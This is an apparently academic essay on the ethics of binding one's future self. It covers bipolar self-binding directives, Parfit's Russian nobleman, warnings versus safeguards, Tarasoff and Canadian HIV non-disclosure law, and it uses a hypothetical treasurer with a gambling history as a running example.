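The largest body of evidence about what patients want comes from Britain. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) used an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in October 2017. Only 5.6%, including carers, completed it. Of the 932 patients in the final sample, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against it.

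When asked why, 565 patients gave usable reasons. Of these, 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% against. The table shows how often each group gave the main reasons. Many patients gave more than one.

| Reason | In favour (463) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
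| My thinking when ill is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Harm to rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Difficulty in writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Most of the patients justified these directives by describing a definite change in how they thought when ill, and many wrote as if the ill person were somebody else. Ethicists usually defend the directives as a way to get treatment early and prevent harm, but only eight patients explicitly mentioned suicide as a risk that a directive could reduce.

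Some opponents rejected the idea that illness made their decisions worthless. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," wrote one, who claimed a right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and expected that a psychiatrist would never agree to leave mania out of the plan. Others worried that a patient might change her mind while well and forget to update the document, or that relatives might pressure her. A few wanted doctors to have more freedom in a crisis and feared that instructions written a year earlier would get in the way.

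The response rate was so low that we can't infer from the 77% how common this opinion is among people with bipolar disorder. The question also began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", and asked whether others should respect an advance plan, without mentioning force. Some people who answered yes may not have pictured nurses holding them down. But a third of those who gave reasons had been detained involuntarily, so they knew what compulsion was like. Of these 193 people, 165 (85%) were in favour, a slightly higher proportion than among the rest.

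Gergel and colleagues see this as a challenge to the United Nations committee on disability rights, which wants to abolish involuntary treatment but also supports people's right to plan ahead. If a patient's plan asks doctors to treat her even if she later refuses, the committee can't easily support her plan and still oppose all involuntary treatment.

For *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), Potthoff, Finke and colleagues interviewed 17 patients, relatives and professionals in Germany and held a discussion with five researchers. Van Melle and colleagues note that this study and others in countries where the directives had no legal force found concerns about undue influence and about doctors misreading the document. The Dutch patients and professionals talked more about beds, courts and phone calls.

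### The Russian nobleman and his wife

According to *Ulysses revisited* (2024), the usual ethical question about these directives is whether to follow what the patient wanted when she was competent or what she wants when treatment is due. A patient who recovers can tell her doctors afterwards whether they did the right thing. But Parfit's Russian nobleman never recovers his old ideals, so his wife can't later ask the man who held them whether she did the right thing.

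*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes at length Parfit's retelling of the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The young socialist has signed a document giving away the estates he will inherit. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to give it. He regards his ideals as essential to him and tells her that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." He wants her to see the man who then asks for her consent as his "corrupted later self." She promises. In middle age he inherits the estates, no longer believes in socialism, and asks her to consent to revoking the document. She refuses, because she made her promise to the young man and doesn't think the middle-aged man can release her from it.

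Parfit approves of her refusal. He thinks that a person's identity over time consists of overlapping chains of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits. When these connections are weak enough, it makes sense to talk of an earlier and a later self, and Parfit holds that only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it. The young Russian has gone, so no one can release his wife from her promise, just as no one could if she had made it to a friend who had since died.

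Beck grants Parfit two rules for the sake of argument. We can bind only ourselves by a promise, and only the person who received the promise can release us from it. The wife relies on the second rule, but Beck thinks the young man has broken the first. The land will belong to the middle-aged man, and if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has committed someone else's inheritance. The young man was entitled to give away only what his present self would inherit. Had he promised only that, nobody would have asked to revoke the gift.

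Parfit could answer that the husband made no promise about the land. He signed a legal document, and only his wife promised anything. But this hardly helps, since signing away another person's property seems no better than promising it.

Beck then turns to the wife, who is also twenty years older. Parfit says he remembers very little of what happened to him twenty years before he wrote the book. If the husband has become a new self over those years, the wife may well have too, in which case she isn't bound by a promise her earlier self made. If she has changed only partly, some of her obligation survives. But her husband has kept many of his memories and traits, so he should also keep some of his power to release her. Beck says nobody can tell whether his remaining power cancels out her remaining obligation.

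The marriage is also in doubt. She became his wife by making a vow to the young man. If losing his ideals amounts to his death, she is now his widow, but the document gives the power of consent to his wife. Beck concludes that nobody who accepted Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise.

The widow argument is partly a joke, but it makes a fair point. Parfit can't treat the husband's change of values as a death when he asks for his land back and then ignore that death when deciding who is married to whom. Parfit could reply that connections come in degrees and that some commitments need more connection than others. He would then have to explain how much each commitment needs, in a way that shows why the wife's promise to refuse outlasts her husband's power to release her from it.

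The peasants would have been safer if the young man had also promised the land to them and they had accepted. They would then have had the power to release him from that promise, so he would have needed to persuade them as well as his wife.

### Letting oneself off

Even if the nobleman remains the same person throughout, he may be unable to bind himself. Hobbes thought that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", because he can release himself whenever he likes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on obligations to oneself, Marcus Singer made this argument stricter. Anyone who is owed a duty has a right to its performance, and can release the other person by giving up that right. But people can't release themselves from their own obligations. So nobody can have a duty to himself, because he would be both the person who owes it and the person who can cancel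 it.

If the treasurer owed the second signature only to herself, she could therefore let herself off in August. G. A. Cohen replies that a lawmaker who passes a law that applies to everyone must obey it until he repeals it, even if he could repeal it tomorrow. In the same way, the treasurer's rule binds her until she cancels it. The rule protects her more if cancelling it takes many steps.

Another philosopher, Kanygina, argues that releasing yourself from a duty is valid only if you do it autonomously. In her example, Linda, who has diabetes, asks herself what harm a piece or two of cake could do. Linda knows the risks and is being weak and careless, so she hasn't released herself from her duty to look after her health, and her later guilt seems appropriate. On this account, a treasurer who cancels the rule on her way to a betting shop has not validly released herself, though she might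 do so after a month's calm reflection.

Paul Schofield thinks that we owe duties to ourselves at other times of life, and that we can't waive them now because we don't yet occupy the later point of view. A young smoker can't consent on behalf of the lung cancer patient he may later become. Schofield argues that Parfit's nobleman likewise owes it to himself not to severely limit his future choices, so by tying up the estates he may wrong the man he will become. Critics object that this view is too strict, because it seems to forbid taking a medicine that cures a serious illness today but causes moderately bad side effects later.

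The treasurer can stay out of this dispute because she owes the safeguard to the members. The right to it is theirs, so only they can release her from it. It would be sensible to set up the bank's instructions so that only a vote of the members can change them.

### When an illness has changed the person's values

The nobleman changed his own mind, but in some cases it seems truer to say that an illness changed the person's mind. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and has started giving the family heirlooms to neighbours and friends, which brings her real joy. Keeping the heirlooms in the family used to mean a lot to her, but when her daughter Claire reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

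Some philosophers hold that only Ms. Bell's present attitudes can affect what is good for her. Others, including Agnieszka Jaworska, think her present outlook has sole authority while she can still care about things, and that her old values count only after that. Franklin-Hall objects that this makes the benefit to her of keeping the heirlooms in the family disappear and then return. At 85 Ms. Bell cares about pleasing her neighbours, so keeping the heirlooms does her no good. At 88 she can no longer care about anything in Jaworska's sense, so keeping them is good for her again.

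Franklin-Hall suggests asking whether the person is *answerable* for dropping a particular value. She is answerable if she can still understand and appreciate why she once held it, so that it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. If she can, she has revised the old value, and her new view replaces it. If dementia has taken away that ability, she never revised the old value, and it remains hers. In an example he takes from Jaworska, Mr. O'Connor was a religious man who thought it wrong to hasten death for any reason. Alzheimer's disease has eroded his capacity for complex reasoning and with it most of his faith, and he now says he is ready to die. Franklin-Hall would still give his old convictions some weight.

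A person can be answerable even if his old view now seems alien to him. Don meant to stay a bachelor and is now a contented husband and father. He can still see what attracted him to life without a family, so he is not bound by his old plans.

Ms. Bell's pleasure in giving is also part of her good, so her old values don't automatically prevail even if they survive. When old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall imagines the person as she was just before the illness, watching her present self with sympathy and knowing that she will soon be in her position. Claire could ask what that earlier self would want. She might want Claire to put the most important heirlooms away and leave plenty of other things on the shelves for her mother to give to the neighbours.

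Franklin-Hall writes about what is good for a person, setting aside her right to run her own life and the effects on other people. His test still helps with restraints, at least those meant for the agent's own good. The nobleman can presumably explain what he believed at twenty-five and why he stopped believing it. He would be answerable even if his ideals had faded without his noticing, provided he could have thought about them as they faded. So his wife can't defend her refusal by saying that his old values still define his interests. A patient in psychosis may be unable to appreciate why she wrote her directive, so her doctors have a much better reason to follow it.

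The treasurer on her way to the betting shop differs from both, because she understands her reasons for the rule and is about to act against them. Franklin-Hall remarks that it would not be very surprising if we sometimes preferred a person's earlier, more reasonable view to a temporary shift caused by weakness of will. A waiting period suits her well because it gives the shift time to pass.

His test is worrying for anyone close to a changing agent, because an agent may understand its old concern for other people perfectly and still have dropped it. Such an agent is fully answerable, and its new values are authentically its own. That settles what is good for the agent, but other people's claims on it don't depend on whether it still cares about them.

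### If the later agent is someone else

Suppose Parfit is right and a treasurer whose values have changed enough is a new self. The treasurer who rings the bank today then seems to be protecting the club from someone else. We usually have only a weak duty to stop strangers from stealing, so she might argue that she owes the members no more than she owes a club she has no connection with.

This overlooks how the stranger would get hold of the money. Suppose the treasurer resigns and chooses a successor with the same history and 10% chance of relapse, which only she knows about, and gives him sole control of the account. If he gambles the money away, the members could fairly complain about her as well as him, because she put him in a position to do it. Similarly, under the legal doctrine of *negligent entrustment*, a person who lends a car to someone he knows is unfit to drive can be liable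 for the crash.

A treasurer who leaves the account as it is until August does much the same for her later self. She controls access now, knows about the danger, and can close off access before anyone misuses it. This is true whether or not the gambler in August is the same person, and the members' expected loss is £3,000 either way. She also still has a duty to the builder, because she was the one who told him in April that the money would be there, and he will have turned down other work because of it.

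If the gambler is somebody else, the treasurer does lose one reason to act. Unruh gives extra weight to preventing a harm that one would otherwise do oneself, and the harm would no longer be the treasurer's own in that sense. She may leave out a precaution that is worth taking only because of that extra weight, but the second signature is worth requiring without it.

If the earlier agent did nothing to create the danger, little of the duty may remain. The young nobleman didn't make the peasants poor, and he doesn't yet own the land. If the middle-aged landlord is another person, the young man is a bystander who can help the peasants, and he owes them no more than any generous person in his position would. But if he had told them the land was coming, and so they had given up their leases elsewhere, he would have exposed them to the landlord's change of heart. He would then owe them protection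 from it, whether or not he and the landlord were the same person.

### Whose protection, and whose decision

Treating the later agent as another person makes it harder to justify some restraints. You may stop a stranger from taking the club's money, but you may not lock up his own savings because you think he spends them foolishly.

The treasurer in August has no right to gamble with the club's money, whoever she is and whatever she values by then, so a restraint that prevents it takes away nothing that belongs to her. Her earlier self therefore needs no special authority over her later self to impose it. The restraint still holds if her later self disagrees with it, even calmly and for reasons she can explain. She may ask the members to lift it, and the decision is theirs, provided they know what they are giving up.

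The Dutch rules are similar. When a patient's disorder makes him a serious danger to others, a judge can authorise compulsory care even if he never signed a directive. Gloeckler and colleagues explain that this also applies if he refused treatment in advance. The patient's earlier consent matters most before the danger reaches that point, when a directive allows doctors to intervene, often mainly for his own benefit. Because that consent is the main justification for intervening early, it is right that a competent patient can withdraw it.

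The gun lists also suit people who want to protect themselves. They would be much less suitable for a man who has threatened his wife. If he signs up for her sake but can remove his own name after a few weeks, her safety still depends on his state of mind, so she ought to have a say before his name comes off.

The nobleman's restraint benefits others, but it takes away something the later man is entitled to keep. Unless the peasants already have a claim to the land, his wife has to rely on the young man's authority over the older one, and Beck's objections and Franklin-Hall's test both suggest that this authority is weak. Her promise carries some weight. But if her husband has thought about it for years and can say exactly why he changed his mind, it is hard to see why his younger self should decide what happens to his property.

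Many restraints protect both the agent and other people. Suppose the treasurer asks her bank to block payments to bookmakers from her personal account. The block protects her savings, but it may also protect the club's money, because gamblers who have lost their own savings may be tempted to take other people's. If the club still requires a second signature, its members are reasonably safe, and she should be able to lift the block after a waiting period, since the money is hers. If the club has dropped that rule, the block is protecting the members too, and she shouldn't remove it without putting another safeguard in its place.

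## Why warning people and protecting them are not interchangeable

When an agent expects to change, a warning has an advantage over most restraints because the agent can't later undo what people have learned. If the treasurer tells the members in April that she used to gamble, she can't make them forget it in August. By contrast, she may be able to drop the requirement for a second signature, or talk the club secretary into signing blank cheques.

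She can still weaken the warning. In August she might say that she has had treatment, or that she was being dramatic in April, and the members may be relieved to believe her. Memories also fade, and next year's committee may never have heard the warning. It also doesn't stop her from betting, so if the members leave the account as it was, their money is in as much danger as before.

The second signature protects members whether or not they listen to the treasurer, including one who missed the meeting and another who joins next month. It costs the club £200 a year. A warning lowers the treasurer's standing somewhat, and members have to decide how far to trust her and then watch the accounts or find someone else, although they did nothing to create the danger.

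The warning leaves the decision to them. They may replace her, think of a better safeguard, or accept the risk because they like her. If she quietly arranges the second signature, she makes that choice for them.

### Moving hazardous waste

Scanlon uses a case about officials who have to move hazardous waste to discuss what a warning achieves. The officials fence off the site and tell everyone to stay indoors. A woman suffers lung damage because the warning made her curious and she went to look, and a man suffers the same damage because the warning never reached him. Scanlon asks what the officials could say to each of them.

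Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* turns the case into a choice between two policies. Under Inform Everyone, the whole town gets a standard warning, but a woman called Curious visits the site anyway and develops incurable emphysema. Under Vivid Warning, the officials spend more on each leaflet, with pictures alarming enough to keep even Curious at home. But they can't reach everybody, and a man called Walker goes out for his daily stroll and suffers equally serious harm. Voorhoeve expects most people to choose Inform Everyone, because Curious could have avoided the harm and Walker couldn't.

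What Scanlon calls the Forfeiture view explains this easily, because it holds that someone who knowingly passes up a chance to avoid a harm can't complain about it afterwards. Scanlon himself looks at how good a chance the person had to avoid the harm. Warnings generally keep people safe, so he thinks Curious was in a good enough position even though the warning didn't help her. Voorhoeve objects that officials can predict from similar campaigns that somebody will react as she does, so they can't count the standard warning as a benefit to that person.

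Voorhoeve then adds a policy called Low Emissions, in which the officials dig under a cover so that anyone who breathes the dust only coughs for a week. The cover is expensive, so the warning doesn't reach Walker, and he gets the cough. Curious stays at home because there is nothing to see. On the Forfeiture view, the officials should still prefer Inform Everyone, because Walker could complain about his cough but Curious couldn't complain about her emphysema. Voorhoeve thinks they should choose Low Emissions, and he is surely right. People ignore good advice because they are weak-willed, believe what suits them, or never get round to thinking about it. Officials who can foresee this should make the mistake less harmful.

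The second signature protects the members roughly as the cover protects the town. They may need it more, because the townspeople only had to remember their warning for a day. Scanlon also imagines a man of sound mind who hears the warning and forgets it, and holds him as responsible for his injury as Curious is for hers. That may be fair to the man. But the members would have to remember the treasurer's warning through a year of routine business in which she signs every cheque correctly, and it would be no surprise if they stopped checking by June.

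In *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, Stemplowska is more sceptical about warnings than Voorhoeve is. When a tsunami from Chile was due to reach Sydney in February 2010, television and radio carried warnings, yet hundreds of people stood on the beaches to watch and some swam out towards it. She points out that we often know in advance who won't listen. Telling a two-year-old that a biscuit is poisoned, for example, doesn't protect the child.

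Scanlon compares a warning to a vaccine that works for 95% of people, where nobody can tell beforehand whom it will fail. Everyone who receives it gets some protection, including those who fall ill. Stemplowska replies that a warning that attracts Curious to the site is more like a vaccine that always prevents the disease but drives 5% of the people who take it to suicide, and those people could fairly complain. This comparison works only if Curious is as unable to resist her curiosity as a patient is to resist a side effect, and Stemplowska does assume throughout that earlier causes make every choice inevitable. Voorhoeve's argument for the cover does not need that assumption.

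### Whether people who ignore a warning give up their complaint

If the members hear the treasurer's warning, do nothing and lose the £30,000, she might tell them that they knew the risk and have only themselves to blame.

Even the Forfeiture view is little help to her. Voorhoeve suggests that its defenders would still let someone complain if there was no good reason to attach the harm to the option they chose. The officials had a good reason, because the waste had to be moved and they couldn't move it without putting dust in the air. But there is no good reason why a club that keeps its treasurer should lose its savings. The two are connected only because she might steal, and she has no right to impose that risk as a condition of keeping her in office.

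The members can still waive part of what she owes them. If she explains her history and offers the second signature, and they vote to decline it and save the £200, she no longer owes them that safeguard. They have accepted a risk of theft, but they haven't given her permission to steal. If they don't respond, she still owes them the safeguard, because silence at the end of a long meeting is poor evidence that anyone made a decision.

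### What courts have required besides a warning

Open Casebook's *Duty and Special Relationships* gives the facts of *Tarasoff*. According to the complaint by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at a University of California hospital, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior then ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

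In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of Prosenjit Poddar, the patient who killed her. Justice Tobriner wrote that a therapist who finds, or ought to find, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. People often call this a duty to warn, but warning became the main issue partly because a statute shielded the therapists, as public employees, from liability for failing to confine Poddar. One of the therapists, Lawrence Moore, had already told the police about the danger, but that did not prevent Tarasoff's death.

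The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists predict violence far too often and are wrong more often than right. Tobriner answered that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". He added that a warning, unlike confinement, doesn't take away the patient's liberty. A therapist may therefore warn on weaker evidence than confinement would require.

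The treasurer can't use that reason to prefer a warning, because she would restrain only herself, and she consents. If anything, false alarms count against warning in her case. Nine times out of ten she would have worried the members about a relapse that never came, while an unneeded second signature would have cost them £200 without worrying anyone.

Some lawyers cite a federal appeal decision from 1983, *Jablonski by Pahls v. United States*, for the stronger rule that warning the victim isn't enough. Phillip Jablonski had threatened his partner Melinda Kimball and her mother. Kimball took him to a veterans' hospital, where a doctor concluded that he wasn't dangerous. The doctor hadn't sent for earlier records that described his history of violence. He advised Kimball to leave Jablonski but didn't tell her how violent he might be, and Jablonski killed her. The court found negligence. Because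 Kimball never received a full warning, her case is better evidence against vague advice than against relying on a good warning. It also supports the view that an agent should find out how dangerous she herself is before deciding what to tell people.

Under Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical or emotional harm can be negligent if they don't warn of it. This applies when they know or have reason to know both that the risk exists and that those who encounter it will be unaware of it, and when a warning might help. Even if they give an adequate warning, they can still be negligent for not taking further precautions if they can foresee that some risk will remain.

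Section 18 supports the claim that a warning doesn't excuse a failure to protect, but not as a universal rule. A person *can* be at fault even after warning people, depending on whether the further precaution was reasonable, which Hand's test is meant to assess. The section covers only physical and emotional harm, so a court couldn't simply apply it to the club's savings.

The law on dangerous land gives more weight to warnings. In a Texas Supreme Court (2009) case, a truck driver hit his head when he drove over a pothole on a company's land. One judge explained that an owner who knows of such a danger must generally use ordinary care to protect visitors, and that an adequate warning is one way to do so. In a Texas Supreme Court (2010) case, a dissenting judge quoted the older rule that owners aren't liable for dangers their visitors already know about, unless the owners should expect the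 harm anyway.

A warning makes sense for a pothole because a driver who knows about it can easily steer round it. The members could avoid their loss almost as easily by changing the bank's instructions. But the exception applies to the treasurer because she can foresee that they may not get round to it.

The rule for products is closer to the treasurer's situation. LawShelf, a legal education site, explains that makers of a well-designed infant car seat must warn parents about the dangers of misusing it, but an effective warning protects the maker only if the seat isn't otherwise defective. A label on a seat with a faulty buckle wouldn't be enough. The treasurer has left a similar defect in place by keeping sole control of the account.

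In some American states, courts presume that an injured customer would have followed an adequate warning. As ALFA International's *What is the “Heeding Presumption” in Products Liability Warnings Cases?* explains, this moves the burden of proof to the defendant. The presumption is sensible for a company that gave no proper warning, but the treasurer shouldn't adopt it when she plans ahead. She needs to estimate how likely the members are to act, and assuming they certainly will would make her warning look much more effective than it is.

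Lawyers also disagree about how many warnings are too many. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out that a warning is so cheap that omitting it can look careless even if it would have prevented only a few injuries, but that too many warnings may confuse people or teach them to ignore all of them. Rheingold and Feinglass (1997), in *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context*, stress how little a warning costs and how hard it is to measure the harm from "information overload". A manufacturer adding a line to a label can reasonably take their side, but for the treasurer, warning people is a greater burden than protecting them.

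### What a warning would add to the second signature

Suppose there is a five-in-nine chance that the members would act on the treasurer's warning, and that whatever they did would remove nine-tenths of the risk. Her warning would then cut the chance of losing the £30,000 from 10% to 5%, and the expected loss from £3,000 to £1,500. If she gave the same warning after arranging the second signature, the members might respond by replacing her with an ordinary treasurer, and the expected loss would fall from £300 to £150. Suppose also that she values the standing she would lose at £1,000.

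| What she does | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Cost to the club | Cost to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | £3,000 | £0 | £0 | £3,000 |
| Warns the members | 5% | £1,500 | £0 | £1,000 | £2,500 |
| Arranges the second signature | 1% | £300 | £200 | £0 | £500 |
| Does both | 0.5% | £150 | £200 | £1,000 | £1,350 |

A warning is better than nothing, but the second signature alone has by far the lowest total cost. Once the second signature is in place, adding a warning would cost her £1,000 and save the members only £150.

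The members may protest that her embarrassment shouldn't count against their money. That was a strong objection when she proposed to leave the account unprotected. It is weaker now, because adding a warning would be better only if she counted her standing at less than 15% of what it is worth to her. But if the account held more than £200,000, halving the remaining 1% risk would save more than £1,000, and she ought to warn them as well.

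The warning could also make a relapse more likely. If the members stopped inviting her to the bar and watched her hands whenever she opened the cash box, she might become lonely and anxious enough to gamble. With the second signature in place, the warning cuts the chance of a loss from 1% to 0.5%. If the strain doubled her chance of relapsing, the chance of a loss would return to 1%, and she would have paid £1,000 for nothing. The danger can also come from a hearer, as Curious's case shows. A member with money troubles of his own might learn from the warning that one person can empty the account.

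### Whether precautions excuse silence

On these figures, the treasurer should arrange the second signature and say nothing about her past. It is harder to settle whether she owes it to the members to tell them anyway, because people may want information for reasons other than reducing a risk. Canadian courts have faced this question in cases about HIV.

*R. v. Mabior*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2012, concerned a man who had sex with nine women without telling them he had HIV. He was receiving treatment and sometimes used condoms. None of the women caught the virus, but eight testified that they would have refused if they had known. Prosecutors charged him with nine counts of aggravated sexual assault, which carries a maximum sentence of life. They argued that his silence was fraud, which made the women's consent invalid.

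The prosecution wanted the court to hold that people with HIV must always tell their sexual partners. Chief Justice McLachlin agreed that this rule would be clear, but objected that it would criminalise people who behave responsibly and may pose no risk to anyone, and would stigmatise an already vulnerable group. She also considered a rule that would punish only those who lie, but objected that it would give a trusting wife who never asks less protection than a casual date who does.

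The court chose a middle rule, under which a person must disclose HIV if there is a realistic possibility of passing it on. McLachlin reasoned that the more serious a harm is, the less likely it has to be for the risk to count as significant. On the evidence in 2012, a condom combined with a low viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) was generally enough to remove the realistic possibility of transmission. The court therefore restored three convictions where Mabior had a low viral load but used no condom, and upheld an acquittal where he had a low viral load and used a condom.

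In Canada, then, someone who protects a partner well enough can't be convicted on this charge for staying silent. McLachlin said the law had to balance each woman's interest in choosing her partners against the need to confine criminal punishment to serious wrongs. A man who takes every precaution may therefore avoid prison but still have a duty to tell his partner the truth.

The law has since moved further towards excusing people who take precautions. In the Senate of Canada's *HIV Non-Disclosure* (2026), the government's representative said the Attorney General had limited such prosecutions in 2018 where people had taken appropriate steps to prevent transmission. He added that Canada endorses the scientific finding that someone with an undetectable viral load can't pass on the virus sexually. If so, treatment can remove the risk without a condom, and men in the position of the one convicted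 on those three counts may have posed no danger.

On 1 December 2026 Senator René Cormier announced a bill to change the Criminal Code. According to Global News' *Canadian senator seeks to decriminalize some HIV non-disclosure cases*, he wants to stop the law from punishing people who pose no meaningful risk to others, and the justice minister supports that aim. Palliser Post's *Bill S-254 would add intent test to HIV non-disclosure law* (2026) reports that prosecutors would have to prove that the accused meant to transmit HIV. That would protect more than just people who take precautions, because someone who took none but hoped not to transmit HIV wouldn't have meant to infect anybody. Parliament has not yet passed the bill.

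Supporters of reform argue that the present law discourages people from getting tested. In 2012, McLachlin found the evidence for this too tentative. If the evidence is now stronger, it is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that someone who neither protects nor tells a partner has treated that partner fairly.

### When the protection depends on the person who may change

*HIV non-disclosure*, an opinion article by Tamtam published the day after Cormier's announcement, raises an objection that matters for any agent who may change. An undetectable viral load isn't a cure and lasts only while the person keeps taking the medication. The virus usually returns within days or weeks of stopping, and people stop because of side effects, because they lose access to care, or for no clear reason. Tamtam thinks partners should talk honestly about this, but accepts that what partners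 can expect of each other may differ from what the criminal law should enforce.

*HIV, Fraud, Non-Disclosure, Consent and a Stark Choice* criticises the *Mabior* rule on similar grounds. It argues that viral loads fluctuate widely, so people who take their medication, use condoms and routinely keep quiet about their HIV will be falsely confident that the rule protects them. The Canadian government's endorsement of the newer science makes this less worrying for patients on effective treatment. But a partner who hasn't been told about the HIV still can't notice that someone has stopped taking the pills.

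A partner can usually see whether a man is using a condom, but not whether he is still taking his medication. If medication is his only precaution in a long relationship, his partner unknowingly depends every day on his continuing to take it. If he thinks depression might make him stop treatment, the fact that he is safe now isn't enough to justify staying silent. He could tell his partner, or use a second precaution that doesn't depend on his mood.

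The treasurer's second signature has a similar weakness. It works only if the secretary reads what he signs, and he will take more care if he knows why he is doing it. She can partly fix this by asking him to check every payment against an invoice, without mentioning gambling. But suppose a member proposes next year that the club save £200 by abolishing the second signature. If the treasurer keeps quiet, the members will decide whether to give up their protection without knowing why they need it. She then has to tell them the truth, give up control of the account, or persuade them to keep the second signature.

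### Whether the members are owed the fact

Voorhoeve's account of Scanlon helps explain why people may want to know even when they are safe. Scanlon thinks we value choices partly because they help us get what we want, the only reason that mattered in the hazardous-waste case. But we may also want an outcome to express our own tastes and judgment, as when we choose a present. And we may resent having no choice because it suggests we aren't competent to make one.

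Sex involves more than avoiding infection, so the women in *Mabior* might understandably feel wronged even by a partner who had made infection impossible. People choose a club treasurer mainly to keep the accounts safe. If she has done that, most members have lost little by not knowing her history. Some may still feel that she has treated them like children, particularly if she tells them that the second signature is just good practice.

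The members have a better argument based on the treasurer's office. McLachlin noted that in commercial cases judges came to require people in relationships of trust to disclose important facts, even to someone who hadn't asked. She refused to make sexual fraud depend on such relationships, since HIV is just as serious for a casual date as for a wife. But the treasurer holds a position of trust, and the members elect her. They might reasonably count a recent gambling problem as an important fact about a candidate.

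How much her past still matters to members depends on how much risk is left. With the second signature, her chance of causing the loss is 1%, the same as an ordinary treasurer's without one. Members who know about the safeguard but not her past would put it at 0.1%, and so underestimate their expected loss by £270 a year, compared with £2,700 without the signature. That gap seems too small to require a confession that might make her lose every position she holds. But it doesn't justify lying if a member asks her directly whether she has ever had a gambling problem. She may decline to answer, but a lie would take away the member's chance to judge for himself.

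An asymmetry between warning and protecting therefore remains, with conditions. If the agent can reasonably make people safe, she normally can't just warn them and leave the danger in place. She can rely on a warning alone when no reasonable safeguard exists, or when the people at risk understand the danger and decline the safeguard she offers. An agent who has already made people safe may keep the reason to herself if little extra risk remains and the protection will last even if she changes. Even then, she mustn't mislead them, and she must tell them what she knows if they are about to make a decision that is rightly theirs and depends on it.

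The conditions matter most for an agent whose values may change, because she can't count on her later self to maintain the safeguard or to admit when it lapses. If she isn't sure it will hold, she has a strong reason to give people a warning as well, while she still wants them to have it, since they can't unhear it.

### Warning, threat or excuse

"I may harm you later" can be a warning, but it can also put pressure on people. For example, if the members ask the treasurer to give up the account, she might reply, "If you take this away from me, I'll probably start gambling again, and you know I still have the keys to the bar."

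Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), distinguishes threats from warnings by what the speaker would want to do when the time came. Someone who makes a threat commits herself to an act she would otherwise prefer not to carry out, to influence the other person, while someone who gives a warning only reports what she would have reason to do anyway. Robert Nozick draws a similar line in *Coercion* (1969), using the example of an employer who tells his workers that he will close the factory if they vote for a union. If he would close it because he could no longer make a profit, he may only be warning them. If he plans to close it so that they will lose their jobs if they vote for the union, he is threatening them.

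By this test the treasurer may be giving a warning. Perhaps the job gives her life some order, and she honestly expects to fall apart without it. She wouldn't gamble to punish anyone. Still, the members may leave her in charge because they fear what she will do, just as they would have if she had threatened them. And she can't treat her forecast quite as the employer treats his lack of profit, since she could choose not to steal from the bar and has no right to do it.

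If the members changed the locks on the bar, a treasurer who was only warning them would be pleased that the warning had worked, while one who was threatening them would be annoyed at losing her hold over them. So the treasurer can make her meaning clear by handing over the keys as she speaks. She can then truthfully say that she is afraid of relapsing, and the members can decide about the account without fearing for the bar.

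An excuse differs from a warning because it gives the hearers nothing to act on. If someone laughs and says "You know what I'm like with money" as a meeting breaks up, she hasn't told anyone what she might do, how likely it is or what would stop her. But if she takes the money later, she can claim that she told everyone. An honest warning has to give people enough detail to act on while they still can. The doctor who advised Melinda Kimball to leave her partner may have meant well, but he left out the most important fact.

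Arthur MacArthur's telegrams to Washington weren't excuses in this sense, because he named the danger and asked for a transfer. In Katz's imagined sequel, his superiors deserve some blame for ignoring him. But their refusal ruled out only one way of protecting the army from him. He could still have refused to see the broker alone, or asked another officer to approve every use of army transport. If he only sent more telegrams before taking the bribe, he neglected precautions he could have taken without Washington's approval.

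## Who is owed the disclosure

If the treasurer doubts that the second signature will work, she has to decide whom to tell about her past. She could tell all sixty members at the annual meeting, or speak privately to the chairman, who could probably do more to protect the money. But the chairman has no more at stake than any other member, and it would be odd if she could meet her obligation to all the members by telling only one of them.

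### Four kinds of recipient

| Whom the agent might tell | Why she should tell them | What they can do | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed to the harm | She is putting them at risk and they don't know | Avoid the danger, insist on a safeguard or accept the risk | Each person for himself, or a vote if the property is shared |
| People relying on her | She led them to expect something | Change their plans | The person relying on her, for his own losses only |
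| People able to prevent the harm | They can protect those at risk | Supervise her or cut off her access | The people at risk, not the person she tells |
| Public authorities | They act for people she can't name or reach, and the law may require it | Set conditions or withdraw a licence | Nobody, except as the authority's own rules allow |

The same person may belong in more than one row. The club secretary, for instance, is a member with money at risk and can also refuse to sign a cheque. But sometimes the best person to tell is not exposed to the danger.

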